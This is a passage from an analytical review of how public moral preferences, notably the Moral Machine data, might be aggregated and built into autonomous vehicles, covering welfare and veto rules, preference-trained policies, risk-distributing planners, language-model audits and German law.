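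Maximizing average welfare may still leave some people badly off, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximize it while keeping every person or group above a chosen floor. These rules also use a weighted average of the preference vectors, but give extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below their floor. Suppose every crash sets three people crossing on red against one crossing on green. Under the average vector, the car always saves the three, which gives the majority a welfare of 1 and the minority −0.5. To meet a floor of −0.25, the minority's weight must rise from 0.3 to 1.4, which makes the two outcomes tie, and the car must save the three only 75% of the time. Average survivors per crash fall from 3 to 2.5. "Harm" here means that the car makes choices a person disapproves of, not that it hits them, so capping harm can reduce the number of survivors.

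Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules on four datasets, covering kidneys, food donations, responses by language models and the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They present the distribution of welfare under harm caps only for the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people. The caps worked as intended, and average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because of a few people whose floors were hard to meet. For the Moral Machine, they report that picking a random respondent's values would lose 41.8% of the best achievable welfare, the largest loss among the four. The loss was 15.7% for kidneys, where people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered.

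The Moral Machine figures depend on poor models of individual respondents, although the team used only people who had given 100 to 500 answers. In a sample of 200, the models correctly predicted 60.1% of the choices held back for testing. They were also overconfident. Their average log loss, a measure of error, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance. Errors in the vectors make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% is probably too high. The team also used two random halves of the answers to make separate estimates of how each respondent's participation affected everyone else's welfare. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.90 for the kidney data but only 0.08 for the Moral Machine. Caps on harm to individuals would therefore be based largely on noise. Caps for groups are more realistic, because a group's vector combines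 many people's answers.

### One pooled fit or many separate ones

All these rules need a vector for each person or group. Developers of language models usually fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices instead. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

Pooling can favour a different outcome from averaging. In the choice between four people on red and three on green, the majority's utility difference is 1 in favour of the four, and the minority's is 3 in favour of the three. In the logistic model, 73% of the majority and 5% of the minority choose the four, which comes to 53% of the population. A pooled model would therefore favour the four, while the average vector favours the three. If the minority cared ten times as much, 51% of the population would still choose the four. People who are already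 almost certain to choose one outcome can't choose it much more often, so the strength of their preference barely affects the pooled choices.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what a pooled model measures instead. If the model can give every option its own utility and has enough data, it ranks options by Borda count, meaning how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. The ranking then depends on which rivals the survey happens to include. In one of their examples, two equally large groups assign these utilities to three options:

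| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Option 2 has the highest average. But if option 3 makes up 4% of the options compared instead of 2%, the pooled model ranks option 1 above option 2, even with unlimited data. The Moral Machine's program set how often each kind of dilemma appeared, so a vector fitted to the pooled answers may partly reflect those frequencies. Pooling can also favour a compromise that nobody feels strongly about. In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The pooled model ranks medium first, although it has the lowest average utility.

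Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices can't reveal the average of people's utilities. Researchers have to know which answers came from the same person, and even two answers per person allow an approximate correction. The Moral Machine data show which answers came from the same person, but each person gave only a few. A designer therefore has to choose between fitting a separate model to each person, which gives a rough estimate of the average, and fitting one model to everyone's answers, which gives a precise estimate of a different quantity.

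Gölz and colleagues calculate how much welfare can be lost by relying on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how decisively people choose. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

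If β is 5, people choose their best outcome over their worst 99% of the time. The minimum distortion is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable utility. For large β, the pooled model's distortion is at least about twice the minimum. A rule called maximal lotteries comes close to the minimum. It selects an outcome at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in head-to-head votes. In a crash with only two possible outcomes, maximal lotteries has no advantage over the pooled model, because both select the outcome that more people choose.

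Pooling can also be manipulated. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people who waver can gain influence by answering more decisively than they feel. Someone who would honestly spare a boy in seven out of ten similar dilemmas does better by sparing him in all ten. This opportunity disappears if everyone answers with perfect consistency. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) propose the Median-of-MLEs, a learner that takes a median of separate maximum likelihood estimates and approximately removes the incentive to manipulate answers. In the two-group example, though, a median returns the majority's vector.

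### Axioms for learned preferences

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should meet. According to Ge and colleagues, pooled fitting can violate two of them. Pareto optimality requires a rule to respect unanimous preferences, and pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority's ranking whenever a weight vector can produce that ranking.

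Fitting the model to the majority's preference on each pair, instead of to every individual choice, satisfies majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the majorities' preferences and has to produce a weight vector will sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Ordinary voting rules don't face this problem because they can output any ranking, while a weight vector can produce only some rankings. If outcomes differ only in whether one, two or three people survive, for example, no weight on survivors can rank two first.

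Ge and colleagues then construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each option by how many others it beats in majority votes, as Copeland's rule does. It puts the highest-scoring option that some weight vector could rank first in first place, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. At every step it rejects rankings that contradict a unanimous preference. A computer can do this efficiently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposed an algorithm that also handles incomplete and circular preferences and violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

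These axioms don't protect minorities. When 70% of people share one vector, majority consistency requires the rule to adopt their ranking, so the other 30% lose whenever the two groups disagree. Averaging violates majority consistency because its ranking sometimes follows the minority's preference.

### Letting minorities veto policies

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proposes giving minorities a veto instead. Its rules produce a set of acceptable policies, each a weight vector that a vehicle could follow, and leave the final choice to a later stage. Under one rule, the disapproval veto core, a group with a share s of the voters can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and agree that more than a fraction 1 − s of the policies are better. A 30% minority whose members share a ranking can therefore block any policy they disapprove of in roughly the bottom 30% of that ranking.

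The veto helps the minority most when the two groups' vectors are far apart, which is also when averaging helps it least. Suppose the policies in the two-group example are spread evenly across all directions, and the minority disapproves of the 30% it likes least, which are those more than 126 degrees from its vector. If the groups are at right angles, the majority's favourite policy survives, and the minority may still lose every dispute. If they are 150 degrees apart, the minority can block that policy. The closest remaining policy is 24 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins at least 24/150, or 16%, of disputes, compared with 12.5% under averaging.

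A veto alone may leave policies that few people support. The paper's preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the size of the blocking group with the number of voters who approve of the policy. A 30% minority facing a 70% majority could then block up to the 43% of policies it likes least, and each surviving policy is approved by at least half of the voters.

To test these rules, the researchers ran 60 simulated elections in which 137 countries, each represented by its fitted Moral Machine vector, voted on 100 randomly generated policies. Nobody had asked people which policies they would accept, so the researchers assumed either that a country approves of its top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies, or that it approves of policies that agree with it on most of the dilemmas where its preference is strong. In every election, the disapproval veto core accepted at least one policy that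 lacked majority approval. But every election had a policy that all 137 countries approved, and a simple majority threshold never accepted a policy that a minority of countries could have vetoed.

That harmony may come mostly from using countries as voters, since countries differ less from one another than their inhabitants do. When the same researchers used the weights of 301 individuals to decide which kidney patients were acceptable, in 37 of 60 elections the majority threshold accepted someone whom a minority could have vetoed. That test covered a different subject and defined approval differently, so the contrast is only suggestive. Protecting people who disagree with most of their own country would still require using individuals or smaller groups as voters.

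## From learned values to a machine that acts

A fitted utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but a vehicle has to steer. An engineer can connect the two by scoring the available outcomes at the moment of the crash, training a machine to earn high scores, or training it directly on people's choices. Mbrice and colleagues used the second method, and the resulting software driver never swerved left.

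### Scores, rewards and direct training

Scoring is the simplest method, and Noothigattu and colleagues' system uses it. The vehicle learns nothing on the road, but another part of its software has to predict the outcome of each manoeuvre.

In the second method, the fitted function becomes a reward model, R(s, a), which scores an action a in a situation s. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation. A policy is a program that assigns a probability to each available action, and training raises the probability of actions that score well. This method can teach sequences of actions, such as slowing down early to keep more options open. It also adds a source of error, because training tests far more actions than people judged. If the reward model scores one of them too highly, training will make the policy more likely to choose it.

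The third method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy until its own probabilities account for people's choices. If π₀ is the policy before training and π the policy after it, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model with βD in place of the utility difference, where:

D = log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))

Engineers choose β, and a small value lets the policy move far from its starting point.

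Suppose 62% of respondents would swerve in some dilemma. A vehicle that picks the highest utility always swerves, and so does a policy that maximizes reward. A directly trained policy that swerved half the time before training will swerve 62% of the time if β is 1, and 99% if β is 0.1. This technical setting therefore determines whether the vehicle reproduces the split among respondents or almost always follows the majority.

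### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues call their system the Ethical Decision Head. It takes over from an ordinary driving system when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The system has not yet driven a car, even in a simulator. Each of its 200 scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each path. The team trained the policy on 160 scenarios and kept 40 for testing.

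The codebook's utilitarian labels, which give the action that kills the fewest pedestrians, served only as the answer key. For the training signal, the team showed two people from a college population pairs of simulated manoeuvres and asked which was more ethically appropriate. Neither had studied ethical theory. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the answers and combined it with a programmed reward for basic safety:

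R_total = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

The penalty for each pedestrian hit was a separate term that the team left off by default. They then trained the policy on two million decisions. Because each scenario involved only one decision, the team could have simply scored the three actions with the reward model. They used reinforcement learning because they eventually want a system that makes a series of decisions over time.

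The trained policy chose the casualty-minimizing action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team removed the human choices and trained the policy on the programmed reward alone, agreement with the labels peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the model learned this preference accurately. They also see signs of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than harm done by not acting.

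### Faithful learning or failed learning

The 42.5% can't support that conclusion by itself, because nobody had asked the raters to minimize casualties. If they had other values, a policy that learned those values perfectly and a policy that learned nothing would both disagree with the labels. A better test would hold back some of the raters' comparisons and check whether the reward model predicts them. The paper doesn't report such a test or how often the raters preferred self-sacrifice.

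The policy's mistakes suggest a different problem. It never swerved left, although that was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Staying on course was correct in 60 and swerving right in 40. On the full set, a policy that always swerved left would therefore score 50%, and the trained policy could not score above 50%. If the 40 test scenarios have the same mix, it got all 20 of the "left" scenarios wrong and 17 of the other 20 right, which means it followed the casualty rule 85% of the time when the rule did not require a left turn.

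Neither self-sacrifice nor omission bias explains this pattern well. Someone who dislikes active harm should avoid swerving in either direction, yet the policy did swerve right. Mbrice and colleagues estimate that the policy departed from casualty minimization in about half of the scenarios, which is what would happen if it had merely failed to learn one of its three actions. Swerving left may have had special significance in these scenarios, but the paper doesn't report any.

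The reward model may have had too little data to learn from. The team updated it once every 50 rounds of training, using 32 comparisons each time. If a round is one batch of 2,048 decisions, the whole run included only about 20 updates. According to the caption of one of the paper's graphs, the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise". In that graph, the learned reward levels off while the policy's performance by the casualty rule keeps falling. A model that has overfitted to noise has not learned people's preferences faithfully, so the caption contradicts the paper's main conclusion.

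The 90.3% also leaves unclear whether the raters' values or the training method caused the failure. It is the highest point on a training curve, not a test result, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 comes to 90.3%. It does show that the policy can learn the casualty rule from a suitable reward. To find the cause, the team could have simulated raters who always follow the rule and trained a policy on their choices. If that policy also never swerved left, the method would be at fault. The team's Kantian condition can't serve as this check because the correct action there is always to stay on course.

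The finding is weaker than Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. They say it concerns two particular people, but they have not shown what those people preferred.

### From certain deaths to small risks

Even a policy that learned perfectly from survey dilemmas would have learned an unusual task. In a 2021 panel discussion in the magazine Computer, William Widen called the trolley problem an artificial example of a binary choice with certain outcomes. Real driving involves more than two options, and their outcomes are uncertain.

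A vehicle has to identify who is in front of it from sensor data, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), errors in perception and classification are still the main way deployed vehicles fail. Suppose a car uses the invented weights from earlier, 0.9 for a child and 0.5 for an adult, and calculates a 70% chance that a shape ahead is a child and a 30% chance that it is an object with no weight, such as a traffic cone. The expected value of sparing the shape is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is more than 0.5, so the car would hit an adult it has identified with certainty instead. In three out of ten such cases, it would kill the adult to avoid hitting an object.

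Harm is uncertain as well, and people take this into account. In one experiment in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants stated how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before they would put the driver at risk instead. Their threshold rose with the risk to the driver, but more slowly, so many would protect the pedestrians even when the driver faced the greater risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that someone who prefers one certain death to two need not prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two. The first gamble has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 compared with 0.67, but is more likely to kill somebody.

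The Moral Machine dilemmas also begin too late to include options such as approaching more slowly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a young pedestrian in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company contacted the US road safety regulator the same day and that the regulator intended to investigate. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, notes that the child was near a school and argues that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once you consider how a careful human driver would have responded to the surroundings. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly uses the mathematics of acting step by step with incomplete information to argue that other design choices matter far more morally than the trolley problem.

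Most of a vehicle's moral choices are much less dramatic. A car that moves away from a truck on its left gets closer to the cyclist on its right. The added risk on one trip is tiny, but if a million cars do the same, some of them will hit cyclists. Krügel and Uhl gave 1,807 people in Germany a lane-positioning task like the one Horasis describes. Participants again left more room for the fuller car, even when they imagined sitting in the autonomous vehicle themselves and the middle of the lane would have been safest for them. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 participants correctly identified the middle as the safest position, so most of them evidently understood that they were giving up some safety. By contrast, Bonnefon and colleagues' participants were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them. People may find it easier to accept a slightly higher risk than certain death. Moving a picture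 of a car is also easier than buying one, which may explain part of the difference.

These preferences may also differ less between countries. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, most people did not simply minimize the probability of an accident. The Moral Machine's clusters of countries differed most clearly over things like age and status, which a choice of lane position doesn't have to involve.

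### Planners that distribute risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for this kind of driving. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the path that scores best. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum risk as long as a safer one exists, so the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous.

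The planner defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For a road user A who collides with B, that change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues use American crash records to convert this change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1. They leave out age, gender and other personal characteristics, partly to comply with ethics committees and the law.

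They then combine four principles into one cost:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B (Bayes) | The average risk to all road users |
| J_E (equality) | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| J_M (maximin) | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| J_R (responsibility) | The risk to people who helped cause the danger, partly deducted |

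The weights can change which manoeuvre the car chooses. In an invented example, a car can either pass a cyclist closely, with a risk of 1 for its passenger and 7 for the cyclist, or swing wide, with a risk of 5 for each. Passing closely has a lower average risk (4 rather than 5) but a larger difference in risk between the two people (6 rather than 0). If the other terms are equal, the car swings wide whenever the weight on equality is more than a sixth of the weight on average risk.

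The responsibility term needs a correction. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their formula never makes the car increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. But they divide the first term by the number of road users and don't divide the responsibility term. With two road users, the average includes 0.5 times each person's risk, and if one of them is 60% responsible, the formula subtracts 0.6 times that person's risk. The formula would then favor endangering them. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would prevent this.

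Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risk to the planner's own vehicle was about the same as with a selfish planner, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower. Collisions were rare, and the total harm to other road users was similar with both planners, so there is stronger evidence that the planner redistributes risk than that it prevents injuries.

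Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this method estimates risk only from the vehicle's own perspective. A manoeuvre the car rates as safe may still alarm a driver who has the car in a blind spot. Their planner gives equal weight to the car's estimate of the risk and to the risk as it would appear to others. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than with a planner that considered only its own perspective, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car's plans, and the simulated traffic again didn't react. They also write that the earlier planner ignores differences in how severely a collision affects each party. Its formula for Δv does account for these differences, so their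 objection holds only for differences in what road users can see and predict.

Neither planner takes its weights from a survey. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and say the real ones should come from a social consensus, with user studies as the next step. Such a study could be modelled on the lane-positioning task. Suppose a participant wants to minimize v₁p₁ + v₂p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of hitting each neighbouring car and v₁ and v₂ are how much the participant values avoiding each collision. If every centimetre changes both probabilities by the same percentage in opposite directions, the best position is where v₁p₁ = v₂p₂. Someone who chooses the position where the emptier car is three times as likely to be hit therefore considers a collision with the fuller car three times as bad. Unlike a weight from the Moral Machine, this ratio comes from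 a choice about probabilities. Inferring it still requires assuming that people read the probabilities correctly and care only about expected harm.

### What deployed vehicles do

Companies publish little about how their vehicles weigh one person's safety against another's. Martinho, Herber and colleagues wrote in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021) that little was known about which ethical issues the industry was working on, despite a large academic literature on dilemmas.

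Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has since described its training in general terms. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns partly by reinforcement learning, with feedback from a separate system called the Critic. According to Waymo (2026), the Critic looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles the company's cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo therefore does train its vehicles with a learned judgement of good and bad, but the judgement it describes is about how a car drives.

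*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, presents a method that trains traffic models directly on preference rankings, using implicit feedback from recorded driving. These rankings concern how road users move and do not address who should survive.

Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and Waymo in which a vehicle multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability, adds up the results for each possible action, and compares the totals. The calculation includes risks to pedestrians. The patents don't specify who decides the magnitudes, so a company could base them on weights from a survey. Companies can patent methods they don't use, however, so the patents don't show how their cars actually behave.

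None of this is evidence that any vehicle on the road in 2026 uses public preferences about whom to spare, but it doesn't rule that out either, because these documents describe kinds of feedback and calculation without giving the actual numbers. Waymo told Axios that its competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" AI systems, which it considers risky (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This may make the answer harder to find, because a network that turns sensor data straight into steering need not contain any list of weights that a regulator could inspect.

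### Language models and the Moral Machine

Some engineers want to use language models to interpret traffic and even to make decisions, so researchers have asked these models the Moral Machine's questions. A language model has no fitted preference vector, so researchers give it written dilemmas, have it answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and calculate AMCEs from thousands of answers, as they would for people.

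*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four models. Like people, they generally favored saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often stronger. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024; journal version 2025) found the same tendency across 52 models. GPT-4's AMCEs for species and number were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means GPT-4 spared the humans or the larger group in more than 95% of the relevant dilemmas, while people did so in about 80%.

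Updates sometimes reversed a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, but in a later version it was +0.7. A routine update would have switched a car that relied on this model from usually protecting its passengers to usually sacrificing them.

To compare whole sets of preferences, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Distances ranged from 0.6 for a version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for a small version of Google's Gemma 2, with a median of 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones. A model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero, putting it about 1.1 from the study's rounded human values. The median open model was therefore farther from people than a coin toss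 would be, and the median proprietary model was only slightly closer than a coin toss.

Larger models do better on this measure. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 model configurations and reports that the distance is proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size explains only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to people, especially the smaller ones, but newer models were no closer than older ones after controlling for size and reasoning. Almost all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the sizes of the proprietary ones are estimates.

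A world average can hide a failure to distinguish between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* tested four models on 57,600 decisions about whom a robot should help first, such as a choice between three people with dementia and one. The researchers asked the questions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and checked whether the models favoured larger groups, young people and high-status people more strongly for countries where Moral Machine respondents had done so. They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of countries is in the expected order and around 0 if there is no relationship, and found an overall value of 0.086.

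In just over half of the combinations of model, scenario, prompt and language, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. A robot's choices could depend more on which model it used than on where it worked. In English-language dilemmas about status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90% of the time. Adding examples of local attitudes to the prompt raised τ to 0.319, but the researchers based those examples on the same Moral Machine scores they used to judge the answers. The audit also relies on the untested assumption that countries' preferences about who should survive a crash carry over to who should get help first.

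All these comparisons measure similarity to people's answers. The scaling study states that its metric doesn't represent a universal moral standard, and the audit treats its benchmark as a description of attitudes, not as a moral ground truth. But bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions", which their data can't show. The distance can also mislead as a measure of similarity. A model that always gave the most popular answer would predict individual choices as well as any model could, but by this measure it would look too extreme, because its AMCEs would be larger than those of a divided public.

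A model can also score worse for doing what people say they want. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, large majorities wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. A model that ignored these three characteristics but matched the human averages on the other six factors would have a distance of about 0.37, more than half that of the best of the 52 models.

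## Whether public preferences should decide

A machine's match with people's choices matters only if those choices should have some authority over what it does. Awad and colleagues want policymakers to take the choices into account, while Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that would act on them. German and EU law has since ruled out several of the preferences such a system would learn.

### The case for using the choices

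Noothigattu and colleagues turned to the public because philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory for deciding whom a car should spare. This disagreement is a reason to look for a fair procedure, but that procedure doesn't have to be a survey. Parliaments and courts also settle questions on which moral theories conflict, and they have to give reasons for their decisions.

A better argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Pedestrians who never buy an autonomous vehicle will still share the road with it, and engineers and ethicists have no obvious right to decide for them how that danger is distributed. Awad and colleagues argue that neither profession should decide alone. But this argument supports asking everyone at risk, so it offers only limited support for relying on the Moral Machine's visitors, who chose to take part and were mostly young and male.

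Awad and colleagues also argue that people may reject vehicles whose rules they find wrong. Even a solution that ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and kept driving themselves. Governments therefore have a practical reason to find out what people think, whether or not people are right. However, Bonnefon and colleagues' participants were reluctant to buy the kind of car they approved of, so a rule that satisfies the public may still put off customers.

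Finally, Conitzer and colleagues suggest in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that combining many people's moral views could produce a better system than using any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. But combining views also reinforces the mistakes that people share. Suppose a dilemma has a right answer and each of 1,001 people independently has a 55% chance of finding it. The majority will then be right 99.9% of the time. If each person's chance is only 45%, the majority will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

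### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no survey can show what is right. They call inferring an "ought" from an "is" the naturalistic fallacy. If a survey finds that most respondents spare the child, a designer still needs a further premise to conclude that a car ought to do so, such as that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

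They don't find this fallacy in every Moral Machine model. A model that only summarizes a culture's preferences involves no moral claim, and they note that Noothigattu and colleagues promise "credible" decisions, not ethical ones. They also consider whether utilitarianism could justify using the models. A fitted utility measures preference, not happiness, and the preference may come from a personal desire or a prejudice, so a car that maximizes fitted utilities may not maximize welfare.

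A defender of surveys can accept all this and offer a better premise, such as that when several options are lawful and reasonable people disagree about them, a public authority should choose the one the public prefers. This is a moral claim about legitimate government, so the argument no longer relies on facts alone. The new premise is also much more modest, because it applies only to options that the law and basic rights allow. Someone has to identify those options before counting any answers.

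### What dilemmas can be used for

Some critics accept that the public should have a say but think trolley cases are the wrong way to ask. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix argues that researchers who use such dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misunderstand what the dilemmas are for. Foot and Thomson compared cases to find out which differences matter morally. A machine can't pass or fail a dilemma that has no agreed answer. Etienne's *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021) criticizes Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system in particular. Etienne credits the Moral Machine with raising awareness of the ethics of autonomous vehicles, but argues that it pushed other moral issues aside.

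Awad and colleagues respond to a related objection, that these crashes are too rare to matter. They point out that nobody knows how rare such crashes are, because drivers who die can't report a dilemma and drivers who survive may not have noticed one. They argue that people need to agree beforehand on how a car should handle these dilemmas, however rare they are. They add that cars will have to divide risk between road users even when no harm is certain.

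That deals with rarity but not with LaCroix's objection, which is about what the answers can prove. Researchers can use dilemmas to measure opinion, but they misuse them when they treat the average answer as correct. Neither critic's argument rules out asking the public different questions, such as those in the lane-positioning experiments, which concern small risks that every car has to distribute.

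### Prejudice and the choice of features

Some of the preferences look like prejudices. The Moral Machine's respondents favoured executives over homeless people, although people mostly reject that distinction when a survey lets them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker imagine a culture that places less value on members of an ethnic minority. Cars that followed its preferences would have the same bias. They argue that leaving race out, as the Moral Machine does, is itself an ethical choice. In their view, the resulting model is inaccurate because it hides a widespread bias, and ethically unsound because nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain.

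Designers make similar choices when they select examples for a machine to learn from. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It learned good behaviour because its designers had chosen well-behaved people for it to copy, and it might have learned to jostle if it had observed people on a crowded New York street.

Choosing the features settles moral questions, and so does writing rules, because rules have to mention some characteristics and ignore others. The public can also help choose the features. Freedman and colleagues asked people which attributes should affect who gets a kidney before asking them to compare patients. A two-stage survey like this can remove prejudices that people disown when asked directly, but not those that most people endorse, so minorities need protections that don't depend on the survey's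 results.

### Advising a policymaker or running a vehicle

These objections are much weaker against what Awad and colleagues actually propose. They write that any attempt to devise ethics for machines must be "at least cognizant of public morality". They don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion, even on sparing children. But they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

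Evidence about public preferences may be good enough to advise a parliament but too weak to program a car with. A legislator who learns that respondents favour executives can ignore that preference, whereas a car that simply adds up learned weights will include the executive's higher value in every score unless someone has removed it. Policymakers also need less precision, because knowing that most people strongly prefer to spare the young is enough to predict a backlash. The car's software must specify how many elderly people one child is worth, and researchers can only calculate that by making assumptions that the data can't confirm.

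Noothigattu and colleagues would use their system only when the law doesn't determine what the car should do, so their proposal is narrower than it first appears. How much public preferences would decide depends on what the law already covers.

### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission recommended twenty non-binding rules to the transport minister in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A former constitutional court judge led the commission, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop.

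Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when harm is unavoidable. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also bars people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

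Awad and colleagues compared these rules with the Moral Machine's results. Rule 7 matches respondents' preference for sparing humans over pets. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which respondents strongly favoured. It clearly conflicts with their preference for sparing the young.

The two statements in Rule 9 about numbers seem to contradict each other. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on the commission, distinguishes between reducing casualties through general programming and choosing between known victims. To see why this could matter, suppose a car will hit either one person or a group of five, and the six people don't yet know which of them will be alone. Each has a one-in-six chance of dying if the car always saves the larger group, and a one-in-two chance if it tosses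 a coin. All six therefore have a reason to agree in advance that the car should save the larger group.

This reasoning works only if everyone is about equally likely to be in the smaller group. A cyclist who always rides alone has less reason to agree than someone who usually travels in a full car. A similar argument might justify sparing the young. A rule that favours children protects everyone in childhood and puts them at a disadvantage in old age, and many people might accept that trade-off. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would only lose by it. No such argument supports favouring women or executives, because most people don't spend part of their lives as each sex or in each social position. Rule 9 nevertheless treats age like any other personal feature.

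The commission was also sceptical that anyone could program a car to resolve real dilemmas. Rule 5 calls for technology that prevents them. According to Rule 8, decisions between one human life and another depend on the actual situation, so nobody can standardize them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Rule 18 allows systems that keep learning on the road only if they improve safety and don't undermine the other rules. A car that updated its values from new public choices would therefore still have to comply with the ban on using personal features.

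In 2021, the German parliament made part of this binding by amending the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG). Section 1e covers vehicles that operate without a driver in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm, and must give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid putting one person's life or another's at risk, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Manufacturers must formally declare that their vehicles comply. These provisions were still in the Act after its amendment of 12 May 2026.

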